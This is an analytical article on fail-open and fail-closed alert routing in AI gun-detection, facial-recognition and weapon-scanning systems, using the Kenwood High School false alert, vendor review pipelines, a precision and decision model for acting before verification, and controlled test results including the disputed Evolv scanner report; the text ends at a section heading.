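# Fail-Open and Fail-Closed Design in AI Security and Surveillance Systems

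## Fail-open and fail-closed alarms, and how an AI alert reaches the police

On 20 October 2025, police officers pointed guns at a student outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after gun-detection software on the school's cameras flagged him. The Baltimore Banner reported that he had only a bag of Doritos and that safety staff had already cancelled the alert. Programs like this one scan camera feeds in schools, hospitals, shops and transit systems for guns, particular faces or dangerous behaviour, and issue an alert when they find a possible match. Before anyone intervenes, a person usually checks the alert, a step called verification, and can cancel it if they find no threat. Interventions include locking down a building, sending police, and stopping, searching, removing or arresting someone.

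A reviewer may be away from the desk, take too long to answer, or send an answer that gets lost. In these cases, a fail-open system still lets the alert lead to the intervention, while a fail-closed system withholds the intervention. The two behave identically when a reviewer answers every alert promptly and every answer is received, so a buyer can't tell from a smooth demonstration whether a system is fail-open or fail-closed.

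### Locks, firewalls and stored files

Engineers coined these terms for devices that have stopped working. Electric door locks are the simplest example. *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020), a technical bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), defines a "fail safe" lock as one that is unlocked when it has no power and a "fail secure" lock as one that is locked. Both labels refer to the outside of the door, the side with the key. People inside can usually walk out either way, according to iDigHardware's *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure* (2012), a guide for people who choose door hardware. NIH recommends fail-secure locks for most doors, except where somebody may need to get in quickly during an emergency. So even with locks, the right choice depends on what is behind the door and who gets hurt if it is wrongly locked or unlocked.

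A firewall, which filters traffic between computer networks, raises the same choice. Some models have a relay that joins two ports when the firewall loses power, so traffic passes through unfiltered. Palo Alto Networks' *Fail Open*, the manufacturer's manual page for this feature, lists it as off by default. STIG Viewer's *Firewall Security Requirements Guide* (2019), a checklist for auditors, is stricter. It requires a firewall that stops filtering to block all traffic, unless the owner obtains a formal acceptance of the risk of failing open. The checklist also includes a second filtering device that takes over when the main one fails. For an alarm, the counterpart would be a second reviewer who gets the alert when the usual one does not answer, and the choice between open and closed would matter only if all the backups failed.

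The general argument for a closed default comes from early work on computer security. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for software that guards stored data. One of them, which the paper credits to E. Glaser in 1965, is "fail-safe defaults", meaning that the system denies access unless it can identify a condition that permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder reason that a fault in such a system tends to keep out somebody who should get in, which people notice quickly. If the system instead allows access by default and lists the exclusions, a fault tends to let in somebody who should be kept out, and that can go unnoticed for a long time. Human review of an alert is effectively what the paper's glossary calls a "prescript", a rule that people must follow before access and that gives a human being the opportunity to judge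 whether the access is needed.

The argument applies only partly to alarms. Refusing a user a file does little harm, but holding back an alert about a real gun may do much more. The point about visibility is also reversed. If an unconfirmed alert goes through and is false, the people officers search know at once, whereas if a reviewer wrongly cancels an alert about a gun that is never fired, no one may ever find out. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle explains why engineers lean towards the closed default, but it can't settle which default a school should use.

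### Which gate is open?

The term "fail-safe" is confusing because a fail-safe lock unlocks when it fails, while a fail-safe default denies access. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines *fail secure* as a way of shutting down that prevents the loss of a "secure state", but that definition helps only after someone has decided what a school's secure state is.

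If a school's security system starts a lockdown on an unconfirmed alert, a security officer may call the response fail-closed. That correctly describes the doors, which shut with the pupils behind them. For the student whom the camera flagged, however, the alert process failed open, because the alert had consequences without anyone confirming it.

Here, "fail-open" and "fail-closed" refer to the gate between an alert and an intervention, not to the building's doors. A lockdown or police dispatch that starts on an unconfirmed alert is therefore fail-open. An alert that stays on a screen until somebody has looked at it is fail-closed. The terms apply to each intervention separately, so a single system can be both. For example, it might lock the doors immediately but hold the call to the police until somebody has looked at the alert.

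### Guns, faces and behaviour

The systems fall into three families: weapon detection, facial recognition and behaviour analysis. Weapon detection uses either software on ordinary cameras, which can find only a gun that is in view, or a walk-through scanner at an entrance. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) lists both Omnilert, the camera software involved at Kenwood, and Open Gate, a walk-through scanner. Facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, the set of images of people the operator wants to find. Behaviour analysis flags actions such as fighting or loitering, and in schools it can extend to what pupils type. Vendors of gun detection tend to stress how their products differ from the other families. *Inside the ZOC* (2026), a leaflet from Omnilert's competitor ZeroEyes, describes a product that detects only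 guns and uses no facial recognition.

All three make the same two kinds of mistake. A false positive is an alert about something that is not the threat, such as an umbrella, a stranger who resembles a listed person, or two friends wrestling. A miss is a real threat that produces no alert, or whose alert a reviewer wrongly cancels. Precision is the share of alerts that are about real threats, so a system that produces 200 alerts in a year at a school, one of them about a real gunman, has a precision of 0.5 per cent. The base rate is how often the real threat occurs among everything the system examines. In a school corridor it is close to zero, which lowers precision even for good software, because nearly everything the software examines is harmless and could trigger a false positive.

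The number of false positives depends on how replica weapons are counted. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), a Newsweek explainer, reports that some of the alerts in Baltimore County concerned replicas. In those cases the software detected roughly what it is designed to detect, but there was no gunman at the school. A vendor who counts gun-shaped objects as successes will report fewer false positives than a district that counts only threats.

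### From camera frame to patrol car

An alert from a camera system typically passes through five stages, though customers can leave some of them out.

| Stage | The alert moves on if | The alert stops if |
|---|---|---|
| Software | its confidence score reaches the threshold | the score falls short, and no person sees the image |
| Vendor's analyst | the object looks like a gun | the analyst dismisses it |
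| School or building staff | they validate it | they cancel it |
| Dispatcher | the dispatcher sends officers | somebody withdraws the report in time |
| Officer | the officer acts on the report | the officer checks the image or the scene and finds no threat |

An alert that needs a person's decision may get no answer. Depending on the design, the alert then either waits, which makes the system fail-closed, or moves on, which makes it fail-open.

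The software's part takes a fraction of a second. A camera delivers a stream of still frames, and the program searches them for objects that resemble a firearm. According to Omnilert's *AI Gun Detection*, the program also follows the object across several frames to weed out false detections and examines its position relative to the hand and arm. The program then produces a confidence score, its estimate of how likely the object is to be a gun, and issues an alert if the score is above a set threshold.

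The Kenwood alert had a score of 90 per cent, according to the students' legal complaint as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*. The score rates a picture. It does not mean that nine out of ten such alerts are about guns, because the share of high-scoring pictures that show a real gun also depends on the base rate.

A lower threshold produces fewer misses and more false positives. In a statement printed in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, Omnilert said its software sends any object that might be a gun to a trained reviewer, because the company considers a missed weapon the most serious error the system can make. This design is reasonable if the review step reliably stops false alarms. If that step fails open, the false positives that Omnilert knowingly accepts become police calls.

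The vendor's analyst receives the image, usually with a short clip and the camera's location, and quickly decides whether the threat is real. In a press release carried by Police1, Omnilert says verification takes "as little as three seconds" and the response, which can include dispatching police, locking doors and sounding alarms, takes two more. ZeroEyes advertises three to five seconds for its process. These are the companies' own best cases, and they measure speed, not accuracy. An analyst can look at a picture in three seconds but can't call the school to check for a harmless explanation, such as a drama club rehearsal.

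Staff in the building or the district office can check an alert, since they know the place and can often send somebody to look. The dispatcher, who takes emergency calls and sends officers, is usually less able to do so. If the system has a link to the emergency call centre, which ZeroEyes offers, the dispatcher may get the image itself. If the alert comes in by telephone, the dispatcher gets a description, which can leave out the uncertainty in the original alert. According to the timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools, the first officer to reach Kenwood was responding to "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon". An officer who has the image can still stop and look at it, but if that is the only working check, it comes late and in a dangerous situation.

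### How Omnilert and ZeroEyes route an alert

Omnilert, based in Virginia, and ZeroEyes both sell software, backed by human reviewers, that looks for visible guns on a customer's existing cameras. They differ in who decides to call the police.

In Baltimore County, two groups review an Omnilert alert. The company's monitoring staff look at it first, then district staff validate or cancel it. The district says it notifies the police only of alerts its staff have validated. In The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*, Omnilert spokesman Blake Mitchell said the monitoring staff had "verified" the Kenwood image because it closely resembled a gun, and had forwarded it to the district's safety team for "assessment and decision-making". The district cancelled the alert within two minutes. The vendor's "verified" therefore means that an analyst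 thought the object looked like a gun, not that anyone had established a threat.

Alerts can also reach the police by a second route. The district sends alerts and cancellations to other administrators and staff "for awareness purposes". Maryland's Inspector General for Education counted fifteen recipients of the Kenwood alert, ten of them in the police department, The Baltimore Banner reported. According to IBTimes UK's description of the complaint, the district had configured the system to notify administrators and police once the vendor approved an alert, before district staff had decided whether it was valid. These copies do not request officers, but any recipient can phone for help, as Kenwood's principal did. The district's published account does not explain what happens when nobody answers an alert; it covers only alerts that staff validate or cancel.

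Baltimore County's arrangement is one of several available to Omnilert customers. Omnilert's *Verification & Escalation* offers verification by the company's monitoring centres, verification by the customer's own team, or direct delivery of alerts, "verified or unverified", to the customer's security operations centre. A parent who knows only that a school uses Omnilert therefore cannot tell where an alert is held for verification, or whether it is held at all.

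ZeroEyes' own staff decide whether an alert goes to the police. According to ZeroEyes' *Human-Verified Threat Detection*, trained analysts at the company's operations centres review every detection before an alert reaches the customer or first responders. If the threat appears real, they "immediately dispatch police and notify school staff", according to ZeroEyes' page for schools. KTNV, a Las Vegas television station, described the same order at Cornerstone Christian Academy, a private school there, where the company's staff decide and then tell the police and the school's leaders. The school learns of the alert but has no chance to stop it. But a company representative quoted in Vision Systems Design's *PA Transit Authority to Deploy AI Gun Detection System* said the analysts' "dispatch" button sends the alert to whichever security contact the customer has requested, so a customer could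 put its own staff between the analysts and the police.

With one set of reviewers, the police hear sooner and there are fewer handovers at which a message can get lost. But the reviewer who decides may never have seen the school, and a single mistaken judgement goes straight to armed officers. Baltimore County's official route is closer to separation of privilege, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, under which a lock needs two keys held by different people so that no single accident can open it. A second review takes more time, and either set of reviewers could wrongly cancel an alert about a real gun.

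They also work only if no one can bypass the lock. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about systems that save effort by remembering the result of an earlier authority check. If the authority changes, every remembered result must be updated. An alert on a principal's phone is such a remembered result. It still shows what looked like a gun to the vendor's analyst at 7:04 p.m., even after the district's reviewers cancel it. Unless the cancellation replaces the alert on the screen or blocks any call that might follow, the reviewers' decision affects only the people who have read it.

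## When acting before verification is justified

A school shooting may leave very little time to check an alert. According to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville fired ten shots in 17 seconds in January 2025, and the school's software never detected the gun. A 30-second image review that began at the first shot would not have finished before the shooting ended.

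Most attacks on schools are short. *Protecting America's Schools* (U.S. Secret Service, 2019) examined 41 attacks that current or recent pupils carried out between 2008 and 2017. Eighteen lasted a minute or less, 28 lasted two minutes or less, and 34 lasted five minutes or less. Sixteen of the attackers used knives, but shootings follow a similar pattern. *A Study of Active Shooter Incidents in the United States* (Blair and Schweit, 2014), a report for the FBI, collected 160 cases in which someone with a gun was killing or trying to kill people in a populated place. Of the 63 cases whose length could be established, 23 ended within two minutes and 44 within five.

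The case for acting at once is that a missed gun can lead to deaths, while a false alarm frightens people for a while. Software may also detect a gun before the first shot, when a locked door or a nearby officer could still prevent every injury. Holding such an alert for confirmation gives up the best moment to act, and the reviewer may wrongly cancel it.

This argument compares one miss with one false alarm. In practice there may be a hundred false alarms for each real gun, and if the response is armed, some of those false alarms could kill someone too. Whether to wait for verification therefore depends on how many alerts are false, how much harm the delay could cause, and how the intervention could harm people who have done nothing wrong.

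### Why nearly all alerts are false

Three quantities determine precision. The sensitivity, *s*, is the share of real guns that trigger an alert. The false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of harmless objects that trigger one. The base rate, *r*, is the share of all examined objects that are guns. Out of everything the software examines, a fraction *sr* consists of guns that trigger alerts, and a fraction *f*(1 − *r*) consists of harmless objects that do. Precision is the first fraction divided by the total:

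precision = *sr* / (*sr* + *f*(1 − *r*))

In a hypothetical school, cameras examine 1,000,000 objects, one of which is a gun. The software catches 95 per cent of guns and wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of harmless objects. Because nearly all the objects are harmless, it produces on average 100 false alerts and 0.95 real ones, so its precision, the share of alerts that are real, is about 0.9 per cent. Catching every gun would raise precision only to about 1 per cent, whereas cutting the false-positive rate tenfold would raise it to about 9 per cent.

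A reviewer who rejects 95 per cent of false alerts and passes 98 per cent of real ones would leave about five false alerts and 0.93 real ones, raising precision to about 16 per cent. A second, equally good reviewer whose mistakes were fully independent of the first's would leave 0.25 false alerts on average and raise precision to about 78.5 per cent. Together they would wrongly reject about 4 per cent of the real alerts. Real reviewers look at the same picture and tend to be misled by the same objects, so a second review usually helps less. If the second reviewer accepted every false alert the first accepted, precision would stay at roughly 15 per cent.

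Nobody knows the base rate of guns in school corridors, but shootings are rare. The FBI counted 34 active-shooter incidents in the United States in 2025 and 24 in 2024, according to WaterISAC's *FBI Report* (2026), a bulletin from a security information service for water utilities. That count depends on definitions. Riedman, in *Missing school shootings in the FBI's 2025 Active Shooter report*, points out that the list omits the attack on the Annunciation School in Minneapolis, which he calls the worst school shooting of that year. Guns are more common than shootings, since a pupil may carry one and never fire it. The base rate for guns is therefore higher than an estimate based on the FBI's count of shootings, but the average harm a detected gun would have done is lower.

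### A rule for acting first

Suppose an alert comes in, and *p* is the probability that it is real. If the school acts at once and the alert is false, the intervention does harm *H* to people who posed no threat. The expected loss from acting at once is therefore (1 − *p*)*H*.

If the school checks a real alert before acting, the delay causes a loss *D*, and the reviewer may wrongly cancel the alert, with probability *m*, which adds a loss *M*. If the alert is false, the reviewer catches it with probability *c*; otherwise the school intervenes and causes harm *H*. The expected loss from checking first is *p*(*D* + *mM*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)*H*.

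Acting first is better when its expected loss is smaller. False alerts that would get past the reviewer do the same harm either way, so they drop out of the comparison. This leaves:

*p*(*D* + *mM*) > (1 − *p*)*cH*

The left side is the harm the check causes when there is a real gun, and the right side is the harm it prevents when there isn't. In the invented school there are about 105 false alerts for each real one, and the reviewer would stop 100 of them, so acting first is justified only if *D* + 0.02*M* is more than 100 times *H*. Once one reviewer has passed the alert, *p* is much higher, and skipping a second, equally good check is justified only if *D* + 0.02*M* is more than about five times *H*.

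Other evidence can raise *p* too. If a teacher phones to report shots in the same corridor as an unreviewed alert, the alert is probably real, and there is little reason to wait for someone to check the image.

The rule counts a loss the same no matter who suffers it. Someone who thinks the state should be especially reluctant to point guns at innocent people can give *H* more weight, and someone who thinks a school's first duty is to prevent a massacre can give more weight to *D* and *M*. The rule can't settle that disagreement, but it shows how much extra weight either side would need.

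### What a delay costs

Whether a delay matters during a short attack depends on the response being delayed. If an attack ends after two minutes, a patrol car that takes five to arrive will miss it whether or not someone first spends 30 seconds on verification.

Officers who came from off campus ended none of the 41 school attacks that the U.S. Secret Service studied. Twenty-one attackers stopped without anyone intervening, school staff ended nine attacks, students ended four, and a weapon malfunction ended one. Officers who were already at the school ended the other six. Outside police arrived within a minute in only one case, when they were already in the building with drug-sniffing dogs. They took one to five minutes in 13 cases and five to ten minutes in 11.

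For a call to outside police, then, *D* was probably small in most of these attacks. It wasn't zero, because six attacks lasted longer than five minutes and the wounded need help after the shooting stops. The study also covers only attacks by current or recent pupils, which killed 19 people in total. Blair and Schweit's broader collection includes the 2012 attack at Sandy Hook Elementary School and a nearby home, which alone killed 27. At least 107 of their 160 shootings ended before police arrived and could engage the shooter, so an earlier arrival might have mattered in up to 53. Campus Safety's *FBI Report Frequency of Active Shooter Events Has Increased* gives a median police response time of three minutes for the incidents it describes between 2000 and 2012, and saving 30 seconds matters more when officers are that close.

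The loss from a wrongly cancelled alert, *M*, is also less than the full toll of the attack, since people in the building can still raise the alarm. Somebody notified outside police within a minute of the start in 16 of the Secret Service's cases, within five minutes in 12 more, and later than that in nine. *M* is therefore the loss from starting the response when somebody phones instead of when the camera first picks up the gun.

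Little is known about how long a gun is visible before the first shot. Both studies time attacks from when they began, not from when the gun appeared. A prompt alert could save everyone if the attacker walks down a corridor with a rifle for two minutes, but it may come less than a second before the first shot if he draws a pistol from his waistband and fires. Only 14 of the 41 schools in the Secret Service study had security cameras, so the study couldn't easily have measured this.

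Seconds probably matter more for a lockdown than for a police response, because a teacher can lock a classroom door long before a patrol car arrives. But 36 of the 41 attacks started and ended in the same place, and a lockdown mostly protects people elsewhere. Lockdowns may still have helped, since at least 28 of the schools had lockdown procedures and some attackers may have stayed where they were because the other doors were locked. Nobody can tell from these cases how many lives a faster lockdown would save.

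An officer stationed at the school can benefit most from an early alert. Such an officer was on duty during 20 of the attacks and reached the scene within a minute in at least 12 of them. Alerting that officer directly could help more than alerting a police station several miles away, but it also sends an armed person towards whoever the camera flagged.

### What a false lockdown does to pupils

The evidence here mostly concerns drills, but in a false lockdown, unlike in a drill, pupils have reason to think there is a gunman in the building.

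The evidence is thin even for drills. *School Active Shooter Drills* (National Academies, 2025) identified around two dozen studies of how drills affect pupils and school staff. Only one, with 74 pupils, had a control group. A single research team in central New York produced more than a third of the studies. The National Academies report called the evidence "limited and mixed". Some studies found that pupils felt better prepared after drills, and others found more fear or distress.

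The committee was much firmer about deception. It advised schools never to make pupils or staff believe that a real attack is happening, and listed this among the practices with a high likelihood of psychological harm. A false lockdown also makes people believe this, though nobody intends it. The National Academies based this advice largely on professional consensus, so it gives good reason to think that false lockdowns do harm but doesn't show how much.

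Some of the best-known evidence, however, is more reassuring. Schildkraut and Nickerson (2022), in *Effects of Lockdown Drills on Students' Fear, Perceived Risk*, surveyed more than 10,000 students in a large urban district before a first drill, after it, and again after training and a second drill. The students became less fearful and thought themselves at lower risk. Surveys like this are usually anonymous, so researchers can't follow the same pupil from one survey to the next, a weakness the National Academies committee described. These students also had training between the drills. Practising a routine could plausibly reassure people while an unexplained alarm frightens them, so a school can't use this result to show that false lockdowns are harmless.

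Some pupils also suffer more than the average suggests. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Effectiveness and Psychological Impact of Active Assailant Lockdown Drills in Maryland Schools* surveyed 7,597 students in 59 schools in the first half of 2025. Most reported no distress from drills, but a minority felt more fear or worry, particularly girls, Black students, English learners and students in special education. Its review of earlier research also linked unannounced drills and realistic simulations to more fear and anxiety. A false lockdown is unannounced, and pupils experience it as real. *Drills or Distress?*, a study of adolescents, recommends special care for students with disabilities, mental health problems or past trauma.

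The harm to each pupil may be modest, but a lockdown affects the entire school. Campus Safety's *School Lockdowns Could Have Psychological Effects on Children* cites a Washington Post analysis which found that more than 4.1 million American students went through at least one lockdown in the 2017–18 school year, while about 25,300 experienced gunfire on campus. That is about 160 students in a lockdown for each one who experienced gunfire. This ratio isn't a false-alarm rate, because many of those lockdowns may have had good reasons, such as a nearby threat. The Post also found that many districts don't track lockdowns or their effects, which helps explain why *H* is hard to estimate.

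### What an armed response can do

Officers who answer a report of a gun arrive expecting one, and this can make harmless things look or sound dangerous. On 25 January 2024, three Chicago police officers responded to an alert from ShotSpotter, a system that uses microphones to detect gunshots. As one of them got out of the car, fireworks went off with a loud bang, and the officer fired towards a minor standing near a house. COPA (2024), the city's police oversight office, reported that the shot missed and that no one recovered a weapon. It did not say whether the alert was false, but the case still shows how an alert can put an armed officer where an ordinary noise nearly leads to a death.

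Replica guns are a greater danger. American police shot and killed 86 people who were carrying fake guns in 2015 and 2016, according to Washington Post data in CBS News' *86 people carrying fake or toy guns killed by police*. Four were under 17. These deaths didn't result from AI alerts, and some of the people may have threatened others. The count also leaves out encounters in which police didn't shoot, so it can't be used to calculate the risk of a single encounter.

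From the figures, *H* appears to vary a lot between false alerts. A bag of crisps looks like a gun for a few frames, but an officer who sees it properly can recognise the mistake. A realistic toy still looks like a gun to both the reviewer and the officer who arrives, so review is less likely to stop the alert. The false alerts that get past reviewers may therefore be more dangerous than average, and a school that estimates *H* from mistakes that are easy to recognise will set it too low.

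Death isn't the only harm. The officers at Kenwood didn't fire, so counting only deaths would show no harm there.

### One alert and three interventions

Under the rule, the same alert can justify acting first with one intervention but not another, because each has its own *D*, *M* and *H*. The table continues the example of the invented school and assumes that a check takes 30 seconds. It measures losses in lives, averaged over all real guns, including those that nobody would have fired. The last column shows the largest harm per false intervention at which acting first is still worthwhile. All the values of *D* and *M* are made up, but they assume, based on the evidence, that a short delay matters more for a lockdown than for police who have to drive to the school.

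| Intervention | Loss from delay (*D*) | Further loss from a wrong cancellation (*M*) | *D* + 0.02*M* | Act first if *H* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent request to look | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
| Lockdown | 0.1 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.0012 |
| Armed dispatch | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.00012 |

The silent request asks a security officer or a member of staff to check the camera or the corridor. The school should send it immediately, without waiting for the vendor's analyst, because checking a false alert takes only a few minutes. Looking through a camera is better than walking there, because the alert might be real.

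Whether to lock down a school before checking the alert is a close decision. In this example, acting first saves 0.12 lives for every 100 lockdowns that a check would have prevented. If the school has 1,000 pupils, that means locking down about 830,000 pupils for each life saved. Some parents would accept this, since most of the children will be fine by the evening. Others would reject it, especially if their own child is among the minority who are badly affected. Better evidence on false lockdowns could favor either choice.

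The case for acting before verification is weakest for armed dispatch. Acting first saves one life for about every 8,300 avoidable armed responses. If more than one in 8,300 of those responses killed somebody, the policy would kill more people than it saved, even without counting the harm to people who had a gun pointed at them. Nobody knows how often these responses kill someone. But a delay would have to do far more harm than the table assumes to make sending armed police on an unchecked alert look worthwhile, and the Secret Service cases give little reason to expect that in most schools. A school next door to a police station, or one facing a specific threat that day, could reasonably decide otherwise.

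Officers can also set off while the reviewer is still checking. If the drive takes three minutes and the check takes 30 seconds, a prompt recall turns most false dispatches into wasted trips, which makes *H* much smaller. This works only if a reviewer is at the desk to send the recall and it reaches the officers before they reach the student.

A school can estimate *p* by recording which of its alerts were real, although real guns are so rare that it may need data from many schools. It can estimate *c* and *m* by slipping test images into the reviewers' queue. *D*, *M* and *H* are much harder to estimate because they depend on what would have happened if someone had acted differently. The last column of the table helps here, because a school that can't say exactly how harmful a false lockdown is may still be able to judge whether it is worse than the break-even value.

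### When nobody answers

So far the rule has assumed that a check is coming. If the reviewer never answers and there is no backup, holding the alert means losing every real one and stopping every false one. Both *m* and *c* are then 1, and the rule becomes:

*p*(*D* + *M*) > (1 − *p*)*H*

This makes acting easier to justify. In the invented school, the break-even harm rises from 0.0012 lives to about 0.01 for a lockdown, and from 0.00012 to about 0.001 for an armed dispatch. Both are almost nine times higher because the school now risks losing the whole benefit of a real alert, rather than a 30-second delay and a 2 per cent chance of a wrong cancellation. This is the best argument for a fail-open system, and it is much stronger than the argument for skipping a reviewer who is available.

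A reviewer's failure to respond doesn't make the alert any more likely to be real. In this example, it is still about 99 per cent likely to be false. If a second person could look at the alert within another 30 seconds, the original rule applies again with a somewhat larger *D*, and for an armed dispatch this will usually mean asking that person first.

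## Controlled tests of gun, face and behaviour detection

Controlled tests can measure sensitivity and the false-positive rate, two of the quantities that determine precision. Testers decide in advance which people or objects count as targets, send targets and non-targets past the sensor, and count the alerts at a fixed threshold. Because they know the right answer each time, they can also count misses. A school usually can't count misses, since nobody knows how many guns came through the door without setting off an alert.

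*Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, is one of the more careful examples. It tests a program that recognises faces in live video. In 2022, 401 people recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff, about ten times each, among the ordinary crowd. Each wore a barcoded badge so that staff could log every walk. The laboratory later ran the recordings through Corsight's software twice. In one run, the watchlist included the walkers' photographs, so a walk without a correct alert was a miss. In the other, it held only about 180,000 custody photographs of other people, so any alert about a walker was false.

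### What a lower threshold costs

At a threshold of 45, the software found 93.8 per cent of the walkers on the watchlist and raised false alerts on 1.20 per cent of walks. At a threshold of 63, it found 83.1 per cent and raised no false alerts. The laboratory expects the number of false alerts to be proportional to the length of the watchlist, so a list of 18,000 photographs should produce a tenth as many.

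The table applies those rates to one day on Oxford Street, when about 38,000 people passed the cameras. It assumes a watchlist of 18,000 photographs and a crowd that included 20 people on it. The figure of 20 is invented.

| Threshold | Listed people found, out of 20 | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 18.8 | 46 | 29% |
| 50 | 18.3 | 20 | 48% |
| 55 | 17.9 | 7 | 73% |
| 60 | 17.3 | 2 | 90% |

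As the threshold falls, each extra listed person found comes with more false alerts. Lowering it from 60 to 55 gives the police about nine more false alerts for each extra listed person they find, compared with about 60 when lowering it from 50 to 45. The bottom row is the least certain, because the rate at threshold 60 is based on two false alerts about a single walker.

If every alert led directly to a stop, officers using a threshold of 45 would stop 46 wrong people in a day, so the right threshold depends on what happens to alerts that nobody reviews.

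Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes a real choice of this kind. The force runs Corsight's software at a threshold of 55 and asked Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, whether to change it. He advised that lowering it to 51 would find 1.7 per cent more people but raise false alarms by 0.23 per cent, and that this was not necessarily worthwhile. He also advised against going above 55, because the police would miss more offenders. The 0.23 figure fits the results for the full list of 180,000 photographs, so with a shorter list, lowering the threshold to 51 would raise false alarms by less.

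### Guns on ordinary cameras

A gun usually fills a tiny part of a surveillance picture. *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Video* (2025) gives this as the main difficulty, along with poor video, obstructions and similar objects held at unusual angles. *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) attributes misses to a hand, another person or blur hiding the gun, and false positives to gun-like shapes in the background.

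The method in that paper also examines the person's posture. This can rule out a gun-shaped bracket on a wall, because nobody is holding it, and can help detect a half-hidden gun when the person is in a shooting stance. The paper shows examples of both. Posture should help much less when somebody holds a harmless object the way people hold guns, which is the harder problem for a school.

*Intelligent Image Sensing for Crime Analysis* (2025) describes an earlier experiment on that problem. Its database contained six objects that people hold in similar ways: a pistol, a knife, a smartphone, a banknote, a purse and a card. The method reduced false positives by splitting the choice among six objects into simpler two-way decisions. But schools contain many other objects, such as the bag of Doritos at Kenwood, and software trained on only these six may still have trouble with them.

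These are research systems, whereas schools buy commercial products that run on their own cameras. There appears to be no public, independent test that gives detection and false-positive rates for Omnilert or ZeroEyes. The closest is EUSD's *Omnilert Gun Detection Test Performed 08/31/2022* (2022), a school district's notes on a morning when armed officers walked around two of its sites.

One car park camera produced no detections at all. The software missed an officer with a rifle at the far edge of the picture, which the district thought understandable because the image there had only about 20 pixels per foot. (At that density a seven-inch handgun is about 12 pixels long.) But it also missed another officer who drew his weapon and held it up well within the advertised range. A second car park camera produced only two detections, both after the light had improved, although an officer had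 walked around with a rifle for a long time. Indoors the results were better but still below what the district expected. An office lobby camera produced seven detections. In a school lobby, the software detected a handgun in the foreground but missed a clearly visible rifle in the same frame.

The notes don't record how many chances the software had to detect a gun, so they don't give a detection rate. The exercise didn't measure false positives either, because the officers carried only guns, and no harmless objects such as umbrellas or phones. It is also four years old, and Omnilert may have improved its software since. Still, a customer learned in one morning that one of its cameras was nearly useless for detecting guns, and other districts could copy the exercise cheaply.

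ZeroEyes points instead to its designation under the SAFETY Act, a US law that limits liability for anti-terrorism products. ZeroEyes' *What Should You Expect From Our Gun Detection Technology?* says the designation means the Department of Homeland Security has validated how the company builds its software and handles its data. According to Defense and Munitions' *ZeroEyes achieves full SAFETY Act Designation*, only technologies that have been "thoroughly tested" receive the full designation. This is some evidence that the product works, but a school can't use it to calculate precision. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, argues that policymakers and the public need the false-positive and false-negative rates.

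Ordinary cameras can't find a gun under a coat. *Concealed Handgun Detection using WiFi Signals* (2026) tests a way to detect one from how a body and the objects on it disturb a wireless signal. Up to four people moved around an area of 12 square metres carrying things like phones and water bottles, whereas earlier studies mostly used objects that stayed still. This is progress, but detecting a gun among four people in a small area is still much easier than detecting one at a busy school entrance.

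### The disputed test of Evolv's scanner

Evolv Express is a walk-through scanner that is supposed to distinguish weapons from laptops and keys, so that visitors needn't empty their pockets. The University of Southern Mississippi's National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4) tested it at a professional football match in Columbus, Ohio. In March 2022, Evolv announced that the scanner had scored an average of 2.84 out of 3 across 41 functional areas, and called NCS4 a "fully independent third party".

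NCS4 also wrote a private version, which the security research firm IPVM obtained and shared with the BBC. The scanner detected many types of gun 100 per cent of the time, but knives far less often. BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* reported a score of 1.3 for large knives, which the scanner missed in 42 per cent of 24 walkthroughs. IPVM puts the overall detection rate at 53 per cent for knives, some of which were never detected, and 92 per cent for very small pistols.

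The public score of 2.84 was an average in which showing a red icon when the scanner lost its connection counted as much as detecting knives. A buyer who saw only that score could not have known that the scanner was good at finding most guns but poor at finding knives.

The BBC reported that Evolv did not contest the private report's conclusions. The dispute is about how the public version came to omit them. IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* draws on more than 1,000 pages of documents and reports that Evolv paid for the exercise, largely wrote the criteria and marked up at least 14 drafts. Evolv staff deleted a statement that knives "were not consistently detected" and changed "will" to "may" in a warning about false alerts from items such as umbrellas.

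Evolv replied that it had only commented and asked for clarification, which it called standard, and had never requested changes to the scores. IPVM counters that a day before publication, Evolv's marketing chief asked whether NCS4 could delete a low score for the scanner's audible signal. NCS4 kept that score. It said it controlled the original document, used tracked changes only to collect feedback, and had the evaluators approve any changes to their comments.

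Evolv's reason for secrecy is partly reasonable, because a list of knives that get through would help an attacker. But Evolv could have published the overall detection rate for knives without naming any models. In defending NCS4, its director said that such exercises lack the controls needed for validation and that the reports are not "a validation of capabilities". This contradicts Evolv's publicity, which had presented this report as a validation.

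For schools, the most serious gap in the test is that NCS4 did not try laptops, umbrellas or large drinking cups, the objects most likely to set off the scanner at a school entrance. The exercise therefore measured misses much better than false positives, and a school could not learn from either version of the report how many bags its staff would have to search.

Customers can also change the sensitivity, so one detection rate doesn't describe every installation. According to IPVM's *NFL Distances Itself From Evolv*, an Evolv sales manager described using a less sensitive "B setting" at the perimeter of the Super Bowl. IPVM says this setting misses some guns by design, to reduce false alarms. The NFL distanced itself from the claim. Evolv also told the BBC that a British government body had tested its scanners, but Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims* reports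 that the company later withdrew that claim.

### Faces, thresholds and demographic groups

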